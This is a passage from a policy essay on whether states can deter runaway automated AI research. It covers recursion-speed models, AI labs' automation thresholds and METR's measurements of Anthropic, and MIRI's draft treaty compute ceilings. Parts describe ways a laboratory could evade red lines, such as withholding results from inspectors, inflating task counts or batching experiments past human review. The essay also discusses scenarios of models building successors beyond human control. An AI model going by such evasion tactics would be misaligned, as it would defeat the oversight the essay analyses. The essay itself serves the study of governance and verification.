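China, or anyone else, could draw the line at fully automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs was designing the next generation on its own. This line also falls at a natural break, as Altman recommends, because either some people are directing the research or none are. But AI research would approach that point gradually. Abecassis observes that automation is already under way and that the help researchers get from each new model will increase smoothly. Anthropic, for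 example, reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

Suppose humans keep a tenth of the work, measured by the time it takes, and AIs do the rest almost instantly. The project then runs ten times as fast, which is the speedup that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns about, but it isn't fully autonomous. A rival could get most of the advantage without crossing a red line at full autonomy, so that line would fail the first of Abecassis's conditions.

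Drawing the red line earlier, at the development of models capable of automated research, would catch such a project. Abecassis found that this line would have to be very broad, because better programming models tend to be better at AI research too. A state that obeyed it might have to give up its next coding assistant, and a state that built the assistant anyway would look to a foreign government much like one preparing a recursion.

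A red line against carrying out fully automated AI research would leave companies free to sell programming tools, but it would be crossed late. A red line against the capability to do such research would be crossed earlier, but it would also cover products that AI companies and their customers regard as harmless.

### Days, months or years

How long a state can wait before acting against a rival's AI project depends on how fast an intelligence recursion would run. Abecassis warned that a recursion might move too fast for any response, but he gave no figure. Hendrycks and Khoja took him to mean days to weeks, while their own estimate was months to years.

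If a recursion runs at a steady ten times the ordinary pace, and a foreign government takes four weeks to detect it and another four to respond, the project makes 80 weeks of ordinary progress, or about a year and a half, before the response arrives. If superintelligence is five years of ordinary progress from the starting point, the recursion takes six months to reach it, and the response arrives with more than four months to spare. If superintelligence is only a year and a half of ordinary progress away, the response arrives as the project finishes.

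A real recursion would probably not run at a steady speed. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software quality *A* improves according to

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where *E* is the amount of effective research labor, λ measures how strongly progress responds to more labor, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AIs do all the research, better software means proportionally more research labor, either because the same chips can run more AIs or because each AI is more capable. *E* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, and slows if it is smaller.

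Estimates from the history of three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. The model starts at roughly the current rate, with software improvements doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, and progress reaches ten times its present pace after about 17 months.

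Eight weeks into such a recursion, by contrast, progress would be only about a tenth faster than today. A government that noticed the start could take its four weeks to respond, and several more months to negotiate, without losing much. If it noticed only once progress had become spectacular, the same eight weeks would bring 80 or more weeks of ordinary progress. Most of the warning time would come while AI progress still looked normal. Even Chan and colleagues say it is tricky to pin down exactly what would count as an intelligence explosion.

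Their estimate could be wrong in either direction. Progress accelerates only if the ratio of λ to β exceeds 1. The central estimates for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of them the range of plausible values extends well below 1. If the true ratio is below 1, a state might risk a war to stop a recursion that would have gradually faded anyway. The historical data also come from years when companies were buying far more chips each year, which may have made research look more productive than it was. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. And if partial automation has already sped up research by the time it is fully automated, the first doubling would take less than 4.5 months.

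Ord gives a reason to think that models of this kind overstate how explosive a recursion could become. If the doubling times kept shortening at the same rate, there would be infinitely many doublings within two months of the tenfold mark, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is impossible. Ord traces the problem to what he calls the generation time, the time from one AI to the successor it builds. However much better each generation is than the last, progress could become infinite in a finite period only if the generation time shrank rapidly toward zero.

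The time needed for training helps a foreign government, up to a point. If every generation needed a three-month training run, no new generation could appear within eight weeks of the start. But AIs might shorten the loop, for instance by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Ord expects the period of fastest acceleration to end when they can't shorten it any further.

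Forecasters have moved in the same direction. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its model in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) to include the time developers need to train new systems before they benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the three forecasters also imposed a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations to allow for unforeseen delays. He thought takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, because AI would also speed up chip production. The forecast interval runs from when AI can replace a leading company's programmers to when it matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it starts before a recursion in the strict sense and ends before superintelligence.

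The work published in 2026 thus fits Hendrycks and Khoja's "months to years" better than "days to weeks", though it rests on simplified models and little data. Other governments would still have little warning if they discovered a long recursion late.

### The circularity objection

Governments would be much more likely to detect the start of fully automated AI research if they could inspect one another's laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AIs might do some of the inspecting. The AIs would examine code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to its declared limits, so that no foreign official saw any secrets.

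Superintelligence Strategy relied on the threat of sabotage to win such inspections. Abecassis called this circular, since a state can't make the threat without first being able to detect a recursion. The only alternative he saw was to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, such as other data centers or targets outside AI. But he considered this unprecedented, noted that states have good reason to resist blackmail, and warned that anyone who coerced information this way would have to check it very carefully before trusting it.

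Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another circular problem, which is that MAIM can work only if key decision-makers already believe in it. For deterrence to slow AI development without a conflict, governments must already expect sabotage if they press ahead. That expectation depends largely on whether they believe their rivals regard advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as the key to domination. Leaders who found the idea fanciful would treat the red line as a bluff, and might learn otherwise only when their project failed or came under attack.

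Hendrycks and Khoja think the process can start small. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology projects without a special doctrine, and in their judgment security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax. Early, limited sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far, even if no line had been agreed beforehand. States that wanted to avoid this friction would then have a reason to accept verification, which would also make earlier lines enforceable.

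Whether espionage would be enough at first depends on what spies could learn. Chan and colleagues list evidence that would help detect the start of an intelligence explosion, including the share of research contributions that AIs produce and how fast algorithms become more efficient. Most of this evidence exists only inside the companies, which use new systems internally before releasing them, so research could become heavily automated with no outward sign. Spies would need continuing access to internal records, and a company that improved its security for innocent reasons could cut them off. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that spying depends on such access. They advise companies to protect their models from terrorists, but consider protection from superpowers implausible and likely to raise the risk of escalation.

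The time available for moving from espionage to inspections is also uncertain. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, points to a later date. The word "fully" is again awkward here, since a laboratory that had automated 99% of its research would still, on a literal reading, be doing AI-assisted research.

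Governments could also get some of the information without threatening anyone. Chan and colleagues urge governments to require domestic AI companies to report standard measures of research automation to them and to independent auditors, which would help domestic safety whatever other countries did. China would not see reports made to the US government, but the two countries could later agree to exchange some early-warning signs. Chan and colleagues also want countries to clarify whether and how they would deter another country from "scale-ups of automated AI R&D".

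A scale-up can happen at any level of automation, so a red line on scale-ups could apply before AI research is fully automated. Hendrycks and colleagues and Ord both mention, as a possible restriction, a limit on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. This limit would cover a project in which humans still do a tenth of the work and progress is ten times faster, which a ban on full automation would miss. It would also allow the slow, supervised recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. But rivals would need a measure of progress that they both trusted, and a company could appear to stay under a monthly limit by holding back its best results when inspectors tested its models.

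## How AI companies measure the automation of their own research

Some AI companies have already set lines for the automation of their own research. They are far better placed than a foreign government to know when they have crossed one, because they own the models and records and can question the people involved. Yet Anthropic, whose line is unusually detailed, was unsure in August 2026 whether it had crossed that line.

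### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The July 2026 version has a threshold for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power. For now Anthropic applies this test only to AI research. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

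In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, it would make two normal years' progress in one, for a gain of nine times nine, or 81-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because twice as much research can yield less than twice as much progress.

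Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model would reach the highest threshold for self-improvement by being a superhuman research scientist, or by helping to produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months in a row. A lower threshold was a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had one level for AI that had substantially accelerated progress, without specifying by how much, and another for AI that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

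If AI doubled a laboratory's rate of progress, the laboratory would cross Anthropic's threshold but remain far short of OpenAI's highest one, a fivefold speedup. Governments that used these definitions for a red line would first have to choose between the two.

Crossing this threshold also has milder consequences than a red line implies. Anthropic itself plans to strengthen security, log all critical development work and publish reports on the risks. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone.

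### A threshold that moved

In 2024, Anthropic was testing whether its models could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, it split its threshold for AI research in two, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

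In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level work, though Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible. In April it changed the wording again, because readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could be read as doubling the productivity of researchers.

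There are good reasons to revise a definition that has proved hard to apply, but a foreign government would notice that the line had moved further away just as the models were getting close to it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a leading laboratory's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the laboratory will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects laboratories to act on an obvious danger that falls outside their definitions. A company can treat its thresholds this flexibly because it only has to satisfy itself, whereas a state that might be attacked for crossing a line needs to know that the other side will interpret the line the same way.

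### Just under two, or just over

Anthropic regularly reports on the risks from its models, and its August 2026 report covered the models it had by July 15. By then, its Claude models were writing a large majority of the code that went into its products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic judged that this made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident in this judgment than before. Its clearest tests had also saturated, meaning the models scored too high for the tests to show further improvement.

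Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic's central estimate, just below two, appeared only in a private version of the report. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall value plausibly exceeded two. The nonprofit METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

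In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a less cautious claim than his company's report. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

METR then attempted its own measurement, with much better access than outsiders usually get. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

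The uncertainty around that figure matters more for a red line than the figure does. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

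Anthropic's threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause of the speedup. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that this information could speed up other AI developers. The explanation is reasonable, but it reveals a serious difficulty for deterrence, because the records that would best show a rival whether a company had crossed the red line are often the ones that would help the rival catch up.

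Anthropic's other test, whether models could replace its researchers, is no more conclusive. An unreleased model meant only for internal use scored 62.8% on an evaluation of this ability, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, the company's leading model in the spring. But on a general capability index, it was only about a month's normal progress ahead of Mythos 5, the company's newest released model. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic hadn't trained it in the general skills the index measures. An observer would have seen little of this progress by following only the index and none by following only released models.

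These problems also affect public models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### What researchers would look for

AI researchers disagree about what would show that their work is being automated. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry. The interviewers asked participants what would change their minds about how close automated research was. The most common answer was AI getting better at coding, but others mentioned AI completing tasks that take a person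 40 hours, a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, or nobody being able to understand how a model works.

Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on red lines, so their doubts can't all have come from thinking the danger was remote. One called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another thought that AI research might be automated without much consequence, in which case a ban would have done harm without any benefit. A third expected that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Five clearly preferred requiring companies to report what they were doing, and often raised the idea before anyone had asked about it.

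The sample was small and far from random, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. But events have since supported one of the complaints, that the more concretely a red line is defined, the less closely it matches the danger. A score on a fixed test is about as concrete as a red line can be, and Anthropic's models have now saturated its clearest tests even though people still direct the company's research.

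Fifteen of the researchers distinguished running experiments from coming up with the ideas behind them, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real obstacle was validating ideas, because an AI can easily produce many but then has to tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student expected that skill to be extremely hard to automate, since even experts with decades of experience struggle with it.

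Research leaders at an AI company need the same skill to decide which problems are worth a month of computing power and which results to build into the next model. Counting the experiments that AIs run would not show whether humans or AIs make those decisions.

Some companies are open about their goals. The Chinese company Zhipu, for example, has said that it aims to build a "fully self-training" model. This is a change from how a Chinese professor described companies in China to Field and colleagues, as "very application oriented" and mainly wanting to make money. But Washington can't tell from the announcement how much of its research Zhipu has automated so far.

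### From 60% to 95%

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to self-improvement and proposed a speed limit to prevent its most extreme form. In a passage that Lifland reproduces in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Amodei described self-improvement as a broad spectrum. It runs from using AI to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years, to models that each build their successor with no human involvement or understanding. He wanted "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes".

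A hypothetical laboratory that moves along the spectrum over eleven months shows why that is hard. AI's share of the research is measured by the hours people would have needed to do it. The last column gives the fastest pace the laboratory could reach, compared with having no AI, if the AIs did their share instantly.

| Month | AI's share | What is new | Fastest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | AIs write the code and run the experiments that researchers choose | 2.5 times |
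| March | 70% | AIs propose experiments and researchers pick from the list | 3.3 times |
| May | 80% | AIs choose the small experiments, researchers the large ones | 5 times |
| August | 90% | AIs choose all the experiments and managers approve them in weekly batches | 10 times |
| November | 95% | AIs draft the plan for the next model and a committee approves it | 20 times |

If a rival threatens to sabotage fully automated AI research, the laboratory never crosses that line, because the committee is still in place in November. If the rival instead threatens to act against "substantially" automated research, the laboratory automates a little at a time, like Schelling's child wading deeper into the water, and no step clearly crosses the line. AIs already did more than half the work in January, but little had changed since December. In March, the researchers still made every choice. The August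 change was to office procedure, and a government would struggle to explain to its allies why it had sabotaged a foreign company over that.

Each step also has an innocent explanation, which may well be true. For example, the AIs may be making fewer mistakes, the staff may be overworked, or a competitor may have already done the same. Nobody needs to have planned the move from 60% to 95%, although salami tactics usually suggest a plan, so spies who looked for one might not find it.

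Each additional percentage point of automation raises the maximum pace of research by more than the one before. Going from 60% to 90% raises it from 2.5 to 10 times the pace without automation. Going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20 times, a larger gain than all the earlier automation produced. By then the rival has let larger increases in the automated share pass without responding, so this one looks minor. Waits for chips and training runs would keep a real laboratory well below these speeds, but would also make its acceleration harder to see from outside.

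### Possible remedies

The rival could set a numerical limit, such as announcing that it will act if AI's share of the research passes 90%. The laboratory would then know where the limit is and would probably stop just below it. But the share depends on how the work is counted. Suppose people complete 400 research tasks a week and AIs complete 600, for a share of 60%. If the laboratory has its AIs run thousands of extra minor experiments that no person would have bothered with, until they complete 7,600 tasks a week, the share rises to 95%, although the people do exactly what they did before. The laboratory could also lower the share by recording a week of automated work as one task. Counting hours, decisions or lines of code would each give a different share, and all of these measures would need someone inside the laboratory to do the counting.

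*Human approval.* A rule that a person must approve every experiment can be met with cursory reviews, though it looks more natural than a percentage. If AIs propose 10,000 experiments a day and 20 reviewers each work eight hours, each experiment gets just under a minute of review.

The rule would be more effective if it set a minimum time for reviewing each experiment. At half an hour each, the same 20 people could approve at most 320 experiments a day. An inspector could check that the laboratory kept to this limit by comparing the approvals with the computing records. The obvious way around the limit would be to combine a hundred experiments into one, so the rule would also need to cap the computing power that a single approval could release.

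A limit on the measured pace of progress would apply to the hypothetical laboratory regardless of what it called its committees. But Anthropic's experience shows that a doubling of that pace is too small to use as the limit. If METR's staff, working inside the company, could not tell a 1.4-fold speedup from a 2.8-fold one, a foreign intelligence agency could not either.

A fivefold speedup, as in OpenAI's highest threshold, would be easier to recognize. If the measurement were proportionally as uncertain as METR's main estimate, a reading of five could mean anything from about four to about seven, all clearly abnormal. But if a government needed eight weeks to detect the speedup and respond, a rival moving at five times the normal pace would make 40 weeks' worth of normal progress in that time. The government could instead ask for talks and access at signs of a doubling and keep threats for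 a fivefold speedup. The rival would still have to accept the baseline, which negotiators could dispute at length, as the change from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models suggests.

Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and that a government agency be able to extend the wait. On November 30, 2026, he announced that Anthropic would try a shorter wait. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

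A rule that a new model must wait 14 days before working on its successor avoids the question of what counts as "fully" automated. It only requires checking whether a model finished on March 1, for example, is working on its successor on March 10. But the effect of a 14-day wait is small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the shorter wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement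 from the loss of human control, in which case six waits of 14 days would add 84 days.

If a waiting period covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a laboratory could also avoid it by training a series of slightly better models. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement, which he admits is generous. Even during a waiting period, the previous model can keep working on the next one.

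The 14-day wait would be easier for a foreign government to verify than a percentage, because an inspector with the right logs could determine whether Anthropic had waited. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work, and METR's staff may be able to check whether it observes the wait. The Chinese government would have to rely on METR's account, and on Anthropic's for anything Anthropic had asked METR to leave out.

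## A limit on training compute in MIRI's draft agreement

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is easier to measure than the share of research that AIs do, because it depends on how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty based on this number in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Abecassis had earlier drawn up the seven conditions for deterrence and argued for triggers based on chips. The draft contains the most exact trigger anyone has published, with figures for the largest permitted training run and the largest cluster of chips that may go undeclared. It also sets out when other governments may act against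 a violator.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made a similar call in TIME in March 2023. He wanted governments to set a worldwide ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and to lower it as training became more efficient. He didn't say how high the ceiling should be. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

### The thresholds

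Under the draft, governments would ban any new training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center. The developer would first have to show its code, data and estimate of the total FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes, and the technical staff could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

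The draft agreement sets a stricter limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments couldn't recall the released models, but Scher and colleagues thought governments could prevent large modifications to them. Each rival could keep using its existing models, which eases the problem of a red line that both have already crossed.

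Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They therefore used training compute as a proxy and set the limit a little below what the leading models of the time had used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3×10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with GPT-4.

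There's no natural break at 10^24, and Altman's work on red lines suggests that a rival can easily erode a limit partway along a scale. A run of 1.1×10^24 is hardly more dangerous than one of 0.9×10^24, and few governments would risk a war over the difference. The supervised band below the ceiling partly solves this. Inspectors from both countries would have approved the size of a run before it began, so a developer who went 10% over would be exceeding a specific written permission. A government that announced the same ceiling by itself, with no inspectors in its rival's data centers, would not have this protection.

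### Sixteen chips

Inspectors can count operations only on chips they know about. The draft therefore gives each country 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory might have.

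Chip speed determines how long a cluster of a given size would take to reach the training ceiling. An H100 can do at most 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format that the draft uses as its standard. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4×10^14 useful operations a second is more realistic. At that speed, one chip does about 3.5×10^19 operations a day, and 10^24 operations take about 29,000 chip-days. The last column below gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard a cluster of each size would be to find.

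| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1 month | Unclear |
| 100 | 9½ months | Starting to become difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | Challenging |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach the ceiling, because they assume a less precise, 8-bit format that makes each chip about two and a half times as fast. Developers couldn't use that format to get around the ceiling, since the draft counts 8-bit operations in full.

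A large cluster shows that a country could break the limit, but it is a poor warning sign that the country is about to do so. The largest clusters are the easiest to find, but they could exceed the limit before any government had time to react. A data center with 100,000 chips might be used to answer customers' questions during the day and complete a forbidden training run overnight, and it is difficult to tell the two uses apart from outside. A cluster of 1,000 chips would leave governments a month to respond, but foreign intelligence agencies might not know that it exists.

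Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP below the level they considered dangerous, so reaching it in seven hours is less alarming than it would be if that much compute were enough for superintelligence. If superintelligence needed 10^27 FLOP, the same 100,000 chips would have to run for almost ten months, and other governments would have most of that time to notice and respond. Nobody knows the real figure, though, and better algorithms would reduce it.

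Failure to declare a cluster is a more useful trigger than the cluster's size. If a country has promised to declare every cluster of more than 16 chips and foreign inspectors find an undeclared cluster of 5,000, they know the country broke its promise without having to work out what the chips were doing.

### Protective actions

The draft allows any member state to take "protective actions" against a project that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the project's home country has joined the agreement. These actions range from cyber operations to military strikes. The state needs credible evidence that someone is developing or about to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement's basic prohibition or its rules on training, chip clusters, chip production, chip use or research.

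On its face, the draft's trigger depends on intent, because the project must be aimed at superintelligence. Intent is hard to prove, so if a developer exceeds the FLOP limits on training without authorization, the draft allows the other members to assume that it aims to build superintelligence, without separate evidence of its motives.

However, the presumption covers only the limits on training. A government that found 5,000 undeclared chips would still need some evidence of their purpose before it could lawfully attack them. This is awkward because undeclared chips are easier to detect than the number of operations run on them. Refusing a short-notice inspection isn't on the list of violations either, although other governments would surely treat a refusal as evidence.

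A state that suspects a violation would normally begin by notifying the accused government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it could ask the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, to order an inspection. The accused government would then have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Except in emergencies, the accuser would also have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force.

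A state that acts must publish a statement, at once or as soon as security permits, to explain the action's purpose, its targets and what would make the state stop. The state may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

These rules are much more specific than Obama's warning of "enormous consequences". Scher and colleagues made them explicit because they think clarity strengthens deterrence, which they consider central to the agreement. The rules still leave some ambiguity, since a member "may" act but doesn't have to.

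The procedure is weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because the Executive Council decides by consensus. Either could veto an inspection on its own territory or block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. They would have to rely on their own spies and on the inspectors already stationed in declared data centers to check on each other. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but avoids this veto, because a majority of those voting on its 15-member council can approve an inspection.

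A large cluster could also exceed the ceiling before the deadlines pass. In the five days a government has to explain itself, 100,000 chips could do about 1.7×10^25 operations, or 17 times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose five days instead of the ten in the Chemical Weapons Convention and suggest that even five might be too many.

### How better algorithms erode the ceiling

Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute or more efficient algorithms, as Barnett (2025), one of the draft's authors, notes in an earlier paper. A ceiling on compute does not restrict improvements to algorithms.

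Scher and colleagues used an estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), estimates that it falls to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today could be matched in two years with about 3×10^23 FLOP (10^25 ÷ 36). Training today's model would take ten times the compute allowed by the ceiling, but training its equal two years later would fall well inside the band where inspectors can approve a run.

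MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate. It compares models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any before them, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that a few wasteful models drove this result. The reader argued that the developers of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match those two with much less.

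The objection is a good one, but it is only partly reassuring. If Grok 3's training wasted compute, a more skillful developer could already have reached the same ability with less. The ceiling would then lose effectiveness more slowly than MIRI's post suggests, but it would also have ruled out fewer abilities to begin with.

Depending on the estimate, the ceiling would remain effective for very different lengths of time. The table shows how long it would take before a developer could match an existing model with a training run of 10^24 FLOP, if efficiency kept improving at a constant rate.

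| Yearly gain in efficiency | Original model used 10^25 FLOP | Original model used 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 years 1 month | 4 years 2 months |
| 6 times | 1 year 3 months | 2 years 7 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1 year 2 months |

This erosion has already gone on for a year. On the sixfold estimate, a training run at the ceiling in November 2026 could produce a model as capable as one that took 6×10^24 FLOP when MIRI published the draft. That is twice what DeepSeek-V3 used, so the safety margin below the leading models of 2025 is probably gone. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and said that negotiators could choose different figures.

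### Kaplan's figures

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic released information that companies usually keep secret. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable at the time. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

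His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 could miss some highly capable models, IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, but since June it has recommended 10^25. The company expects the change to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains its models more efficiently. McCandlish also warned that progress could speed up without larger training runs as AIs take over more of the research on algorithms.

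Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's compute had typically been too high, which may be the most troubling part of the disclosure for a red line. Outsiders usually infer the size of a training run from a company's chips, its prices and its models' abilities, so a company that found better algorithms would appear to have used more compute than it had. A foreign government relying on these estimates might accuse a rival of crossing a ceiling when the rival was well below it, and the rival could disprove the charge only by opening its records.

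In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, backslashN called the figures really bad news for most proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute, and noted that they included the compute for training after the initial run. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and that "most" models might not include Anthropic's largest. If Claude Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and methods had since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

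Nesov's numbers were guesses, but the reply holds for MIRI's ceiling of 10^24, which would probably have caught the leading Claude models released in 2026 unless Anthropic is far more efficient than it has disclosed. The figures are a stronger objection to looser limits, since a red line at 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models released that year.

### Reinforcement learning

When governments first wrote compute thresholds into law, they could largely ignore what happened to a model after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining used to account for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

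Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without any improvement in its pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3 model but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps may not mean much.

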